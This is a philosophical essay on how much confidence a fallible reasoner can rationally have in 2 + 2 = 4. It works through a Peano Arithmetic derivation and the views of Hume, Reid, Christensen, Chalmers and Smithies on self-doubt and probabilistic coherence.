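# How certain can anyone be that 2 + 2 = 4? Rational credence in the simplest theorems

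## What exactly is proved when 2 + 2 = 4 is proved?

The theorem that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be false, but the people who believe it make mistakes, including mistakes in arithmetic. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, therefore ask how strongly a fallible person should believe such a simple theorem. One view is that the person should be completely certain, and that any doubt is an error of reasoning. The opposing view is that nobody who can slip, misremember or hallucinate is entitled to complete certainty about anything, so the remaining question is how small the doubt may be. Philosophers use this example because, if any belief deserves certainty, this one should.

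### Credence, odds and log odds

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a claim thinks it is 99 times as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 99 to 1. In general, a credence of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). The log odds are the logarithm of the odds, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, or in decibels if it is base 10 and the result is multiplied by ten.

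| Credence | Odds in favour | Decibels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 20 | 6.6 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 40 | 13.3 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | 60 | 19.9 |
| 1 - 10^-12 | about 10^12 to 1 | 120 | 39.9 |
| 1 - 10^-100 | about 10^100 to 1 | 1,000 | 332 |
| 1 | no finite ratio | infinite | infinite |

As percentages, 99.99% and 1 - 10^-100 both look "practically certain", but their odds differ by a factor of about 10^96. A logarithmic scale of odds makes that difference clear and also shows how much evidence a credence requires. Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* points out that each observation twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false adds one bit. Starting from even odds, ten such independent observations bring a person to 1,024 to 1, a little over 99.9%. Reaching 1 - 10^-100 takes about 332 of them, with no evidence against the claim. No finite number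 reaches a credence of exactly 1, although one axiom of probability theory gives every logical truth that value.

### The derivation

A proof in the strict sense belongs to a formal system, and the usual system for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the successor of" (the next number after), and symbols for addition and multiplication. The numeral 1 abbreviates S0, 2 abbreviates SS0, and 4 abbreviates SSSS0, so the theorem written out in full is SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0.

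Two axioms govern addition:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

Addition follows two rules. Adding 0 to x gives x, and adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y.

The derivation also needs three rules of inference. Instantiation allows a particular number to replace a variable that stands for every number. The successor rule allows the step from a = b to Sa = Sb. Transitivity allows the step from a = b and b = c to a = c. The ten-line derivation below follows Trinity College Dublin's *A formal proof*, with S in place of its prime marks.

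| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | for all x: x + 0 = x | axiom |
| 2 | SS0 + 0 = SS0 | instantiation in line 1, x as SS0 |
| 3 | S(SS0 + 0) = SSS0 | successor rule, line 2 |
| 4 | for all x, y: x + Sy = S(x + y) | axiom |
| 5 | for all y: SS0 + Sy = S(SS0 + y) | instantiation in line 4, x as SS0 |
| 6 | SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0) | instantiation in line 5, y as 0 |
| 7 | SS0 + S0 = SSS0 | transitivity, lines 6 and 3 |
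| 8 | S(SS0 + S0) = SSSS0 | successor rule, line 7 |
| 9 | SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) | instantiation in line 5, y as S0 |
| 10 | SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 | transitivity, lines 9 and 8 |

The proof is counting up from two, with each step written out. Line 2 is 2 + 0 = 2, line 7 is 2 + 1 = 3, and line 10 is 2 + 2 = 4.

The ten lines use only PA's addition axioms. *Number Theory in Logic* (Keller, 2005) lists seven axioms in all: zero is not a successor; numbers with equal successors are equal; two axioms for addition; two for multiplication; and induction. Induction, the powerful one, lets us conclude that every number has a property if zero has it and the successor of any number that has it also has it.

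The same holds for bigger sums. ProofWiki's *Addition of Natural Numbers is Provable/General Form* shows that minimal arithmetic, a theory without induction, can prove the result of adding any particular numeral to any number. (The argument uses induction to show that these derivations exist, but the derivations themselves don't use it.) Such weak theories lack the general laws. Robinson arithmetic, which is PA with induction replaced by a small axiom about predecessors, proves that 5 + 7 = 7 + 5 but cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. Someone with doubts about induction can therefore still accept 2 + 2 = 4.

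The two addition axioms are so weak that they hold in a universe containing a single object, zero, which is its own successor. In that universe 2 + 2 = 4 is true, but so is 2 + 2 = 5, because every numeral names the same object. Ruling out a rival answer takes more axioms. Suppose SS0 + SS0 were SSS0. Together with line 10, this gives SSSS0 = SSS0. Applying the axiom that numbers with equal successors are equal three times then gives S0 = 0, which contradicts the axiom that zero is not a successor. So "2 + 2 is 4" and "2 + 2 is not 3" are different theorems that rest on different axioms, though anyone who is sure of the sum in the ordinary way is sure of both.

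### Four claims that are easy to run together

Doubt about "2 + 2 = 4" can be doubt about any of the following:

- PA contains a derivation of SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0.
- The sentence is true of the natural numbers.
- PA is consistent: it contains no derivation of a contradiction.
- The derivation that a particular person remembers, or has on paper, is a correct one.

A person could think PA quite likely to be inconsistent and still have no reason to doubt that SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 is derivable in it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a system like PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, but this doesn't make it uncertain whether the simplest sums are derivable. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence in its language, including both SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 and its negation. PA would then be useless as a theory, but each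 of the ten lines in the derivation would still follow from the lines before it.

An inconsistency in PA would cast more doubt on the truth of 2 + 2 = 4, because inconsistent axioms cannot all be true and at least one would have to be given up. The two addition axioms could not produce a contradiction by themselves, because both hold in a universe with only one object.

The step from "derivable" to "true" depends on those two axioms being true of actual numbers. Ansten Klev's *Sind die Zahlformeln beweisbar?* treats them as the definition of addition. On that account, a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is just a calculation that replaces each expression with the one that defines it, and the axioms could hardly be wrong. Not everyone accepts them as a definition (the logician Gottlob Frege objected), and philosophers have long disputed whether numbers exist at all. In *Infinite Certainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky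 says he is unsure what "true" means for such a sentence, but he finds the sum far more credible than any philosophical theory about what the word means. That seems right, because if a theory of truth implied that two and two did not make four, we would have reason to doubt the theory rather than the sum.

Unlike the other claims, the claim about the remembered derivation concerns an ordinary fact about the world, what someone remembers or has written on a sheet of paper. Such facts could easily have been different, and people get them wrong every day. Whether PA contains a certain derivation and whether PA is consistent are mathematical questions, whose answers could not have been different.

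### Necessity and certainty

A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, whereas certainty is a state a person is in. The two words are often used together, but Saul Kripke's lectures *Naming and Necessity* distinguish them, placing necessity in metaphysics and certainty in epistemology. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, and if it is false, it is necessarily false, because each even number either is such a sum or isn't, and computation would show which. Nobody knew the answer when Kripke gave the lectures, so a proposition can be necessary even when everyone is unsure of it.

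Having a proof reduces the room for error but doesn't eliminate it. A reader can work through a proof in a book, think it correct, and have missed something, or, in Kripke's words, "You've made a computation, perhaps with an error." Kripke also considers a person who believes a number is prime because a computer gave that answer. The proposition is necessary, and someone could establish it by pure calculation, but this person's belief rests on the laws of physics and the construction of the machine. Most adults believe that 2 + 2 = 4 at least partly on similar grounds, because they were taught it, remember it, and have found throughout their lives that other people agree.

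If 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be false, then a belief in it cannot be false either, and philosophers have not settled in what sense the believer might be wrong. Adam Leite's *Fallibilism* shows how the usual definition of fallible justification fails here. On that definition, a justification is fallible if a person could have had exactly the same justification while the belief was false. Since a necessary truth cannot be false, every justification for believing it counts as infallible, including a lucky guess.

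The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* offers a repair, using 2 + 2 = 4 as its example. It counts a justification as fallible if it comes from a general way of forming beliefs that can produce false ones. A pupil who learned 2 + 2 = 4 by rote from a teacher bad at most other mathematics has a belief that could not be false, but learned it from someone who is often wrong. Someone who works through a formal proof is much better placed, but people also make mistakes in formal proofs. Leite finds answers of this type not fully satisfying. Epistemologists want to say there is a gap between a person's evidence and the truth of the theorem, but Leite objects that nobody has fully explained what such a gap would be.

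A credence below 1 can at least be about whether a remembered derivation was correct. Strictly, a person has only the experience of having gone through some steps and found them good, and that experience can accompany a bad derivation as well as a good one. A clerk who adds 135,664 and 37,863 and gets 173,527 is right, but one who forgets to carry and gets 173,427 may feel just as satisfied. The first answer is necessarily right and the second necessarily wrong, yet both clerks can sensibly wonder which of them made a mistake. This is not a general theory of fallible justification, and it leaves open whether 2 + 2 is too short a sum for the same doubt to apply.

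A credence below 1 measures a person's uncertainty and does not imply that the sum is vague or approximate. Yudkowsky compares this to a coin that someone has flipped but not yet looked at. The coin may already be showing heads, even though the person doesn't know it. Similarly, someone who is 99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4 is 99% confident that two and two always make exactly four. They do not think that the answer is within one per cent of 4, or that it is 4 ninety-nine times in a hundred.

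### Alleged proofs

*Proofs for a Price* treats "proof", on close scrutiny, as a success term, so something that only looks like a proof is not one, just as a forged banknote is not money. Mathematicians often speak of a "wrong proof", but if "proof" is a success term, a proof cannot be wrong, and "the proof that 2 + 2 = 4 might contain an error" is a contradiction. The sensible doubt is whether an alleged proof, meaning the text or memory that somebody takes to be a proof, really is one. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, coins the term "simil-proof" for an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts. Some simil-proofs are proofs and some are not, and the experts cannot always tell which. The standard illustration is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993. A significant gap came to light a few months later,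 and Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year of intense work to close it.

That case is a poor guide to a ten-line proof about addition. De Toffoli adds that a simil-proof is more likely to be genuine the simpler it is and the more scrutiny it has received, and it would be hard to find one simpler or more scrutinized than that of 2 + 2 = 4.

One could also object that 2 + 2 = 4 needs no proof. Klev recounts that Hobbes, Locke and Kant all took such sums to be immediately evident, without demonstration. Frege replied that 135,664 + 37,863 = 173,527 is plainly not evident at a glance, and that any line between the evident sums and the others would be arbitrary, so even the smallest must rest on demonstration. This reply is weaker than it looks, because some sums could be evident without a sharp line between them and the rest, just as some people are definitely short although no sharp line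 separates short from tall. But the objection still leaves room for doubt, because finding a sum evident is again a state of mind, and a person in that state can ask whether it is reliable.

Leibniz's famous attempt to prove 2 + 2 = 4, in the *New Essays*, has a gap. He defined 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, then argued by substitution that 2 + 2 is 2 + 1 + 1, which is 3 + 1, which is 4. Frege pointed out in 1884, more than a century after the book was published, that the missing brackets hide a step. The definition of 2 gives 2 + (1 + 1), but the definition of 3 applies only to (2 + 1) + 1, and Leibniz did not justify moving from one to the other.

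Frege wanted to fill the gap with the associative law, that x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z. The Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999), an entry in an online library of formal proofs, uses this law to prove the sum for complex numbers, and lists it as one of fifteen axioms and rules. In PA, proving the general associative law requires induction. Klev avoids induction by writing "adding one" as the successor function, which makes the missing step an instance of the second addition axiom.

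Leibniz's slip does not matter much. *Proofs for a Price* allows a proof to contain minor errors if they are easy to fix and leave the conclusion standing, and by that standard Leibniz probably had a proof. Still, his slip shows that a capable reasoner can overlook a step even in this sum. A correct derivation from true axioms guarantees that 2 + 2 = 4, and a faulty one may still reach the right answer, as Leibniz's did. So for anyone who accepts the two axioms, the probability that 2 + 2 = 4 is wrong can be no greater than the probability that the derivation is faulty, and it may be much smaller.

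## Why should a proof leave any doubt at all?

A correct proof guarantees its conclusion, but people have to judge whether it is correct, and they sometimes make mistakes. Hume worked out what this means for arithmetic in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* of 1739. He accepted that the rules of the mathematical sciences are "certain and infallible", but argued that the people who apply them are fallible.

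He therefore wanted a second judgment after every calculation, this time about the calculator. It should rest on "a kind of history of all the instances" in which the person's understanding has gone wrong, set against those in which it has gone right. Hume treated reason as a cause whose natural effect is truth, but which other causes can interrupt. How far to trust a result then depends on how often such interruptions have happened before, and on how simple or intricate the question is. (He went on to demand a further judgment about the second one, and so on without end, but the argument about arithmetic doesn't depend on that.)

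In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican puts a dollar value on this doubt. Suppose someone has to solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. If they have got 95% of such equations right in the past, insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to them. The $50 reflects the solver's record of mistakes, since nobody doubts the quadratic formula.

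Most adults cannot remember ever getting 2 + 2 wrong, so when they apply the same method, they have only successes to count. Millican notes that even with quadratics the case for doubt is less clear for someone with a perfect record, and that exceptionless experience might count as proof in Hume's own sense. But even a perfect record is a finite run of successes, which is compatible with a small chance of failure each time.

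More checking doesn't remove that chance. Hume observed that a mathematician gains confidence with each reading of a new proof, gains more when friends approve it, and is most confident when the whole learned world agrees. De Pierris (2005), in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, explains why Hume thought this could never produce certainty. Whether someone applied a rule correctly on a particular occasion is a matter of fact, and the only evidence for it comes from experience, such as past performance, repeated checks and other people's agreement. Such evidence can make it more probable that the rule was applied correctly, but can't demonstrate it. Descartes had already wondered whether he might go wrong every time he added two and three, but he had to imagine an all-powerful deceiver to make the worry serious, while Hume relied only on the fact that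 people ordinarily make mistakes.

### From long accounts to two single numbers

Hume wrote that merchants seldom rely on the certainty of numbers when an account is long. They lay out their books to give more security than the accountant's skill and experience alone could provide. Nobody claims that the result of a long addition is more than probable. But a long addition can be shortened figure by figure until only "an addition of two single numbers" remains, and Hume argued that even then some doubt is left.

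Part of his argument is that if every single addition were certain, the total would be certain too. This holds up in modern terms, because the chance of at least one error in a calculation is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. If an accountant's total took 1,000 steps and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the steps must have an average chance of error of at least one in 100,000, so they cannot all be certain.

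The reasoning is valid, but it does not show which steps are at fault. Someone adding a long column also has to read the figures, carry digits, keep the place and write down the results. Any of these can go wrong without the person believing that 2 + 2 is 5. The whole 1% might come from misread figures and forgotten carries, and none of it from mistakes in the smallest sums.

Hume also argued that nobody could find the exact point where probability ends and knowledge begins. His argument has the form of a sorites, which moves by tiny steps from a clear case to a doubtful one. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so by repetition a single grain would be a heap. Similarly, if a sum of a thousand figures is uncertain, and dropping one figure never makes an uncertain sum certain, then a sum of two figures is uncertain too.

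Arguments of this form have a bad reputation, and Frege's argument that no line separates evident sums from the rest has the same weakness. But Hume had a reply that isn't available for heaps. He held that knowledge and probability cannot shade into each other, because knowledge is either entirely present or entirely absent. That is plausible if certainty means a credence of exactly 1, since 0.999999 is not a borderline case of 1. So if short sums were certain and long ones were not, the chance of error would have to stop being zero at some particular length. This is possible, but it is hard to see what would produce such a threshold, since lapses of attention seem to become rarer as sums get shorter without vanishing at any particular length.

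In *Skeptics without Borders*, Meeker and Poston (2010) defend Hume's step by comparing it with an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson calls a condition "luminous" if being in it always puts a person in a position to know that they are. He imagines a person who feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that no moment feels different from the next. Just before the person stops feeling cold, the judgment "I feel cold" is true, but a moment later, with no noticeable change, it would be false. A judgment that close to error isn't reliable enough to count as knowledge, so a person can feel cold without being in a position to know it. Meeker and Poston extend this reasoning to simple necessary truths and conclude that our grasp of them isn't luminous either.

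For sums, this suggests that even if certainty begins at some length, people near the boundary can't tell which side they are on. It's less clear that this applies to 2 + 2. Williamson's person may know perfectly well that they feel cold at dawn, a long way from the changeover, and 2 + 2 may be just as far from the sums that people get wrong. The sorites alone doesn't rule out a threshold anywhere above the simplest sums, so a defender of certainty could put it there.

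### Sums seen at a glance

Perhaps the simplest sums escape Hume's argument because nobody has to work them out. Earlier in the *Treatise*, as De Pierris describes, Hume had distinguished demonstration, a chain of steps, from intuition, a single act in which the mind compares two ideas and sees how they are related. Demonstration can go wrong because people forget or confuse earlier steps, which intuition doesn't have. De Pierris thinks that Hume's main target was chains of reasoning, and that intuition seems, so far, immune from his doubt. Other readers think Hume goes further. In *Hume's Radical Scepticism and the Fate of Naturalized Epistemology*, Meeker attributes to him the thesis that none of our beliefs are certain.

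2 + 2 = 4 may not be an intuition in this sense. The formal derivation has ten lines, and most adults give the answer from memory, without deriving it or counting. Descartes thought the weakness of long proofs was their reliance on memory. But someone who pictures two pairs of dots may well see at once that there are four.

Everyday mistakes don't do much to undermine that kind of seeing. Someone who misreads a smudged 3 as a 2 and writes down 4 answers the question on the page wrongly, but the mistake doesn't affect their belief that 2 + 2 = 4. To cast doubt on the belief itself, we would need cases in which a false sum looked just as obvious. The history of errors that Hume recommended would contain plenty of slips and misreadings, but very few people could find a case like that in their own past.

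In *Of Reasoning* (1785), Reid thought that Hume had misused the word "probability". Philosophers contrast probability with demonstration, and ordinary people contrast it with certainty, but Hume contrasted it with infallibility, which nobody claims to have. On Reid's view, people can admit they are fallible and still be certain that two and two make four. If a supposed demonstration contains a false step, it was never a demonstration, so no demonstration has "degenerated" into probability.

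Reid is right about demonstrations, because a proof, strictly speaking, cannot be wrong, but a person still has to judge whether they have one. Reid also granted that a fallible being cannot have the "perfect comprehension and assurance of truth" that an infallible being has. That seems to concede most of what Hume needed, since imperfect assurance sounds like a credence below 1. The two men would still disagree about how to respond. Reid took fallibility as a reason to stay modest and open to correction, but saw no need to lower his confidence in a proof that had survived repeated examination. This is sensible advice, but it fits awkwardly with a credence of exactly 1, because someone with that credence would have no reason to check the proof again and should be willing to bet everything they own against a penny.

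### The theorem and the possible mistake

In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology*, Christensen (2007) avoids most of these difficulties by starting with a single theorem. He imagines that he has proved a somewhat complex theorem of logic, T, and has checked the proof several times. He is extremely confident in T, but he wouldn't bet his house against a nickel on it, because he knows from balancing his checkbook that he can go over a calculation repeatedly and still miss an error. He defines M as the claim that his belief in T is false and came from a cognitive mistake.

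If M is true, then T is false. So his credence that T is false must be at least as high as his credence in M, and therefore:

credence in T ≤ 1 − credence in M

If he gives M one chance in a million, his credence in T can be at most 0.999999. M is narrower than "I made a mistake somewhere", since it also requires the theorem to be false. Leibniz made a mistake when he left out a step in proving 2 + 2 = 4, but the equivalent of M was false in his case because the theorem is true.

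Someone who has proved T and wants to keep a credence of 1 in it could start from the proof instead, using what Christensen calls the certainty argument. A proof is the strongest possible justification. Since M entails that T is false, a proof of T is also a proof that M is false. So anyone who has proved T should be certain of it and give M a credence of 0.

He shows what is wrong with this argument by extending the example. He worked out the proof after having coffee with his friend Jocko, and his palms were sweating, which he put down to excitement. A trusted colleague now tells him that Jocko has been slipping people a drug that makes 99% of them highly prone to reasoning errors, while the other 1% are immune. Those affected notice nothing wrong with their thinking, and the only change most of them notice is unusually sweaty palms. It would clearly be irrational to stay absolutely certain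 of T after hearing this. But the certainty argument would apply just as well after the coffee as before, so it can't be a good argument.

He might be immune to the drug and his proof flawless, but Christensen denies that this would entitle him to ignore the colleague's report. Being immune feels just like being impaired without noticing it, and the report is strong evidence of impairment either way. It may still seem unfair to hold someone with a flawless proof to the standard of people who only think they have one. Christensen agrees that the two are in different positions, because the impaired person made a mistake even before hearing about the drug, but thinks both have to take the report into account.

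The story defeats the certainty argument, but it doesn't show that someone who has heard no such report should have any doubt. Christensen thinks they should. He argues that even a person who has never made a mistake in a calculation has no right to be certain that such mistakes are impossible, and as long as they are possible, he finds it hard to see how anyone could be certain that none has occurred. This argument skips a step, because people can be certain of things that might have been otherwise. Anyone might never have been born, yet a person who wonders whether they exist can be certain that they do. The possibility of a mistake matters only if the person might be unable to tell that it had happened. The drug could cause such a mistake, since its victims feel as clear-headed as ever.

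Chalmers (2012), in *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt*, makes the same point with a fairly easy sum. John has taken an "anti-arithmetic" drug, which leaves any arithmetical belief with at most a 50% chance of being true, and he has just said, correctly, that 57 + 65 = 122. But once John learns about the drug, it seems that his credence in the sum should be no more than 0.5.

This affects people who have never taken the drug. Suppose someone gives a credence of u to having taken it without knowing. Within that part of their credence, the sum can get no more than half, so their total credence in the sum is at most:

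0.5u + (1 − u) = 1 − u/2

If u is one in a million, the limit is 0.9999995. Chalmers accepts that the same reasoning applies to the truths of logic, because nobody can completely rule out having taken an "anti-logic" drug.

But Chalmers also describes a sense in which a credence of 1 could be right. He imagines a thinker, Achilles, who can enter a mode in which beliefs about his own reliability have no effect on the rest of his reasoning. If Achilles is told that he is bad at arithmetic, he believes it but keeps calculating as before. If his reasoning is otherwise perfect, he will reach at least as many truths as a fully rational thinker would, because misleading doubts never hold him back. Chalmers calls the credence that such reasoning supports "insulated", and allows that it may be 1 for a logical truth. This distinction seems useful because a logician who gives every theorem a probability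 of 1 may be describing insulated credence, and can still accept that a real person should leave room for error.

Neither drug example is an ideal test of how certain we can be that 2 + 2 = 4. Christensen proved T after drinking the coffee, so the drug could explain why he believes it. Most people have believed that 2 + 2 = 4 since early childhood, and a drug taken this morning could not have caused that belief unless it had also altered their memories. Such a drug is conceivable, but it would have to do far more than Jocko's, so the possibility that someone has taken it deserves less credence.

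### Ten thousand theorems and one that seems beyond doubt

Someone could accept that nobody can be certain of their own general reliability, but still raise a subtler objection. "I never make logical errors" is a claim about a person and could be false. But T is a truth of logic, and it entails that M is false. So perhaps a perfect reasoner could be certain of T, and therefore certain that M is false, without having any view about how reliable she is.

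Christensen replies with the case of a reasoner who never makes a logical mistake but has never checked her results against anything else, and so reasonably has only moderate confidence in her ability to recognise theorems. If she may be certain of T, she may be equally certain of 10,000 other theorems. Provided she keeps track of them, she can conclude that she has been right 10,000 times in a row. That would take extraordinary ability or extraordinary luck, and she has no good reason to credit herself with either.

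She also can't use her certainty about the theorems as evidence of her ability. Christensen compares this to a driver who checks the fuel gauge to learn how much fuel is in the tank, checks it again to learn what the gauge reads, and concludes from the match that the gauge is accurate. Finding her theorems in a logic book, having other people agree, or getting the same results on several attempts would be evidence, because any of these checks could have gone against her. Someone who tests their grasp of addition by doing sums and judging each answer correct is in the same position as the driver. Counting out two pairs of coins is at least a test that the remembered answer could fail.

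The example is most persuasive when the reasoner is only moderately confident in herself. If she were already almost sure she had been right 10,000 times in a row, it would be much less strange for her to conclude that she had. Christensen says that even very small doubts about her ability should have some effect on her confidence in the theorems. That seems right, but the smaller the doubt, the less the example supports this claim.

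The hardest case Christensen considers is the claim that everything is identical to itself. This takes no working out, and a perfect reasoner might find every theorem just as obvious. Christensen still won't allow complete certainty. Even if there is a special experience of seeing clearly that such a claim is true, he doesn't think he can be absolutely certain that no drug or demon could give him the same experience while he was contemplating a falsehood.

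The argument is most strained here. A clerk who worries about a long addition can say what the error might be, such as a forgotten carry. Nobody can describe a thing that is not identical to itself, and it's almost as hard to describe what it would be for 2 + 2 not to be 4. But we can describe a person to whom some absurdity seems perfectly obvious, and the doubt is that we might be like that person. It arises because false claims can feel obvious, not because anything about this claim is suspicious. Even if really understanding "2 + 2 = 4" rules out being wrong about it, we can doubt whether we really understand it at the moment, since a sufficiently confused person would presumably think they did.

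A doubt this deep can also threaten the reasoning behind it. The step from M to the falsity of T is about as simple as a logical step can be, and a drug that could corrupt the belief in self-identity could surely corrupt that step too. Reid made a similar complaint about scepticism. He argued that every judgment assumes our faculties are reliable, so anyone who suspends judgment until they have a proof of that reliability will never get one. But the doubt here doesn't require suspending judgment, because a person can rely on their faculties, even for this argument, and still give a tiny credence to the possibility that those faculties have failed. Reid himself concluded that we are fallible in all our judgments and that no argument can prove our faculties trustworthy.

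There is a decent reason to keep one's credence in 2 + 2 = 4 below 1. To give M a credence of exactly zero, a person would have to be certain that their mind has no disorder they couldn't notice, and it is hard to see what could justify that. But none of this gives a figure for the doubt. The 99% in the coffee story and the 50% in John's case come from invented examples, and the inequality holds whether the probability of M is one in a hundred or one in 10^100. Hume came closer to a method when he tied the probability to the person's past record and to the simplicity of the question. Such a record is easy to get for quadratic equations, but for 2 + 2 it may not contain a single error, and Hume did not explain how much more confident a person should be when a question is simple.

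## Does probability theory forbid doubt about a theorem?

Someone whose credence in 2 + 2 = 4 is below 1 seems to break a basic rule of probability. The standard theory rests on three axioms, which Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, states roughly as follows:

- No claim has a probability below 0.
- Every necessary truth has a probability of 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

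Many epistemologists treat these axioms as rules for credences and call a person who obeys them coherent. A coherent person is certain of every necessary truth, however hard it is to prove. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

Whether 2 + 2 = 4 falls under the second axiom depends on what "necessary" means. Smithies points out that a narrow reading covers only truths of logic, and that logicians usually don't count arithmetic among them. A broad reading covers everything that could not have been otherwise, but then rationality would have required people to be certain that water is H2O before chemists discovered it. An intermediate reading, from Chalmers, covers whatever perfect reasoning could establish conclusively without observation, which presumably includes simple sums.

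Even the narrow reading allows little doubt that 2 + 2 = 4. The sum follows by logic alone from the two addition axioms, so a coherent person must be at least as confident in the sum as in both axioms being true.

### How one doubt spreads

Doubting a theorem also makes a person incoherent about ordinary matters. Christensen shows this by joining the denial of a theorem T to an unrelated claim. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in T, 0.01 in not-T, and 0.3 in rain tomorrow. What should their credence be in "not-T, or it will rain tomorrow"?

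Since not-T cannot be true, the combined claim is true exactly when it rains, so its credence should be 0.3. But not-T and rain cannot both be true, so under the third axiom their credences add up to 0.31. The person cannot follow both rules, and the same conflict arises with any other claim in place of rain.

The gap between the two answers equals the original doubt. If someone's doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 is one in a billion, their credences about the weather are off by one in a billion. Those credences are still incoherent, but it would be hard to find a decision that the error affected.

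### What a bookmaker could win

The best-known argument for coherence concerns betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in T should consider 99 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if T is true. If they sell the ticket at that price, they will have to pay out the dollar whatever happens, so they are certain to lose a cent.

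The loss is guaranteed only because T is a theorem, which is what the seller was unsure about. Resolving to be certain could lead to a much larger loss. Suppose someone has checked 1,000 alleged proofs, one of which "proves" a falsehood, and cannot tell which. If they are certain of all 1,000 results, they should be willing to bet their house against a nickel on each. If they made all 1,000 bets, they would win $49.95 and lose the house.

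A newer argument for coherence is based on scoring credences by how close they come to the truth. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, accepts that coherent credences are more accurate in certain senses, but denies that this makes them the only rational ones. This seems right for theorems. Certainty in a claim gets the best possible score if the claim is true and the worst if it is false, so the scoring is little help to someone who doesn't know which it is.

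Christensen also considers a betting argument, from the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, that a perfect reasoner should be certain of her own coherence. If she has any doubt, she will accept a bet in which she pays a bookmaker something if she is coherent and he pays her a large enough sum if she isn't. She is coherent, so she loses. Christensen replies that this isn't a real Dutch book, because logic alone does not guarantee the loss. The bookmaker wins because he knows a fact about her that she doesn't, much as he would if he had seen the result of a race before taking her bet.

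### Three ideals that conflict

Christensen still regards coherence as an ideal, but thinks it conflicts with two others. He names the three as follows:

- LOGIC: a person's beliefs should respect logic by being coherent.
- EVIDENCE: their beliefs should fit their evidence, at least on questions that logic leaves open.
- INTEGRATION: their beliefs about a subject should reflect their beliefs about how reliably they think about it.

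A reasoner who never makes a mistake but doesn't know everything can't satisfy LOGIC, EVIDENCE and INTEGRATION together. LOGIC requires her to be certain of T. EVIDENCE requires her to have some doubt about whether her mind is working properly, since that is a question of fact and she has no conclusive evidence about it. INTEGRATION requires this doubt to reduce her confidence in T. Christensen compares this to Murphy's law, because if something could have gone wrong in her thinking about T, then something has. She must either ignore that possibility or doubt a truth of logic.

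He considers some ways out of the conflict. A being who knew everything would have no doubts about herself, but she would also have no credences between 0 and 1, so she could not show anyone how to handle incomplete evidence. A reasoner who never thought about her own reliability would escape it too, but she would be like someone who is certain it is four o'clock because their watch shows four, and has never considered that the watch might be wrong.

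Ideals conflict in other areas as well. Scientists want theories that are simple and fit the data, but often have to give up some simplicity for a better fit, or some fit for simplicity. Christensen thinks more coherence is better if nothing else is lost, but not if it requires unjustified faith in one's own mind.

Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, objects that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. A wishful thinker is irrational because they think badly, and thinking better would fix this. The perfect reasoner can't do any better, yet Christensen still counts her as falling short. Skipper concedes that the perfect reasoner can satisfy each ideal separately, so the objection also needs the principle that someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. Some philosophers reject this principle.

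Skipper's other objection seems stronger. Christensen's three ideals don't determine which of them the reasoner should give up, although the case of the drugged coffee strongly suggests it should be LOGIC. If Christensen agrees, Skipper sees little difference between Christensen's view and the view that rationality never required certainty about T. In practice there may be no difference, since the reasoner should have the same credence on both views. But treating coherence as an ideal helps to explain what is wrong with a person who doubts a theorem for no reason.

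### Certainty for ideal reasoners only

Smithies thinks that an ideal reasoner would stay certain of T even after hearing about the drug, while an ordinary person should not. He relies on the distinction between having a good reason to believe something (propositional justification) and believing it in a reasonable way (doxastic justification). Someone looking at a hen with 48 speckles may have visual evidence that there are 48. But if they would just as readily have said 47 or 49, they don't believe it in a reasonable way.

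On Smithies's account, every logical truth gives everyone a conclusive reason to be certain of it, whether or not they have noticed. A fallible person who learns about the drug still has this reason but can no longer make proper use of it, because they could easily have been just as convinced by a bad proof. They should be less confident as a result. An ideal reasoner can remain certain, because she responds perfectly to the logical facts and would never accept a bad proof.

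Smithies needs to explain why rationality should require perfect knowledge of logic but not of anything else. He borrows an example from an earlier book by Christensen. A hiker knows that she is near a bear cub, and that anyone near a bear cub is in danger, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. She is thinking badly, whereas a friend who doesn't worry about her because he doesn't know where she is merely lacks information.

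Smithies also imagines a demon that deceives people. If it makes someone see things that aren't there, the victim can still be perfectly rational. But if it makes contradictions seem true to them, it seems to have damaged their reason. The same would presumably go for a victim who found it obvious that 2 + 2 = 5. This is a good argument that believing such a thing is irrational, but it is much less clear that a one-in-a-billion doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 is irrational too. Smithies distinguishes ideal standards of rationality from ordinary ones, which allow some uncertainty about logic.

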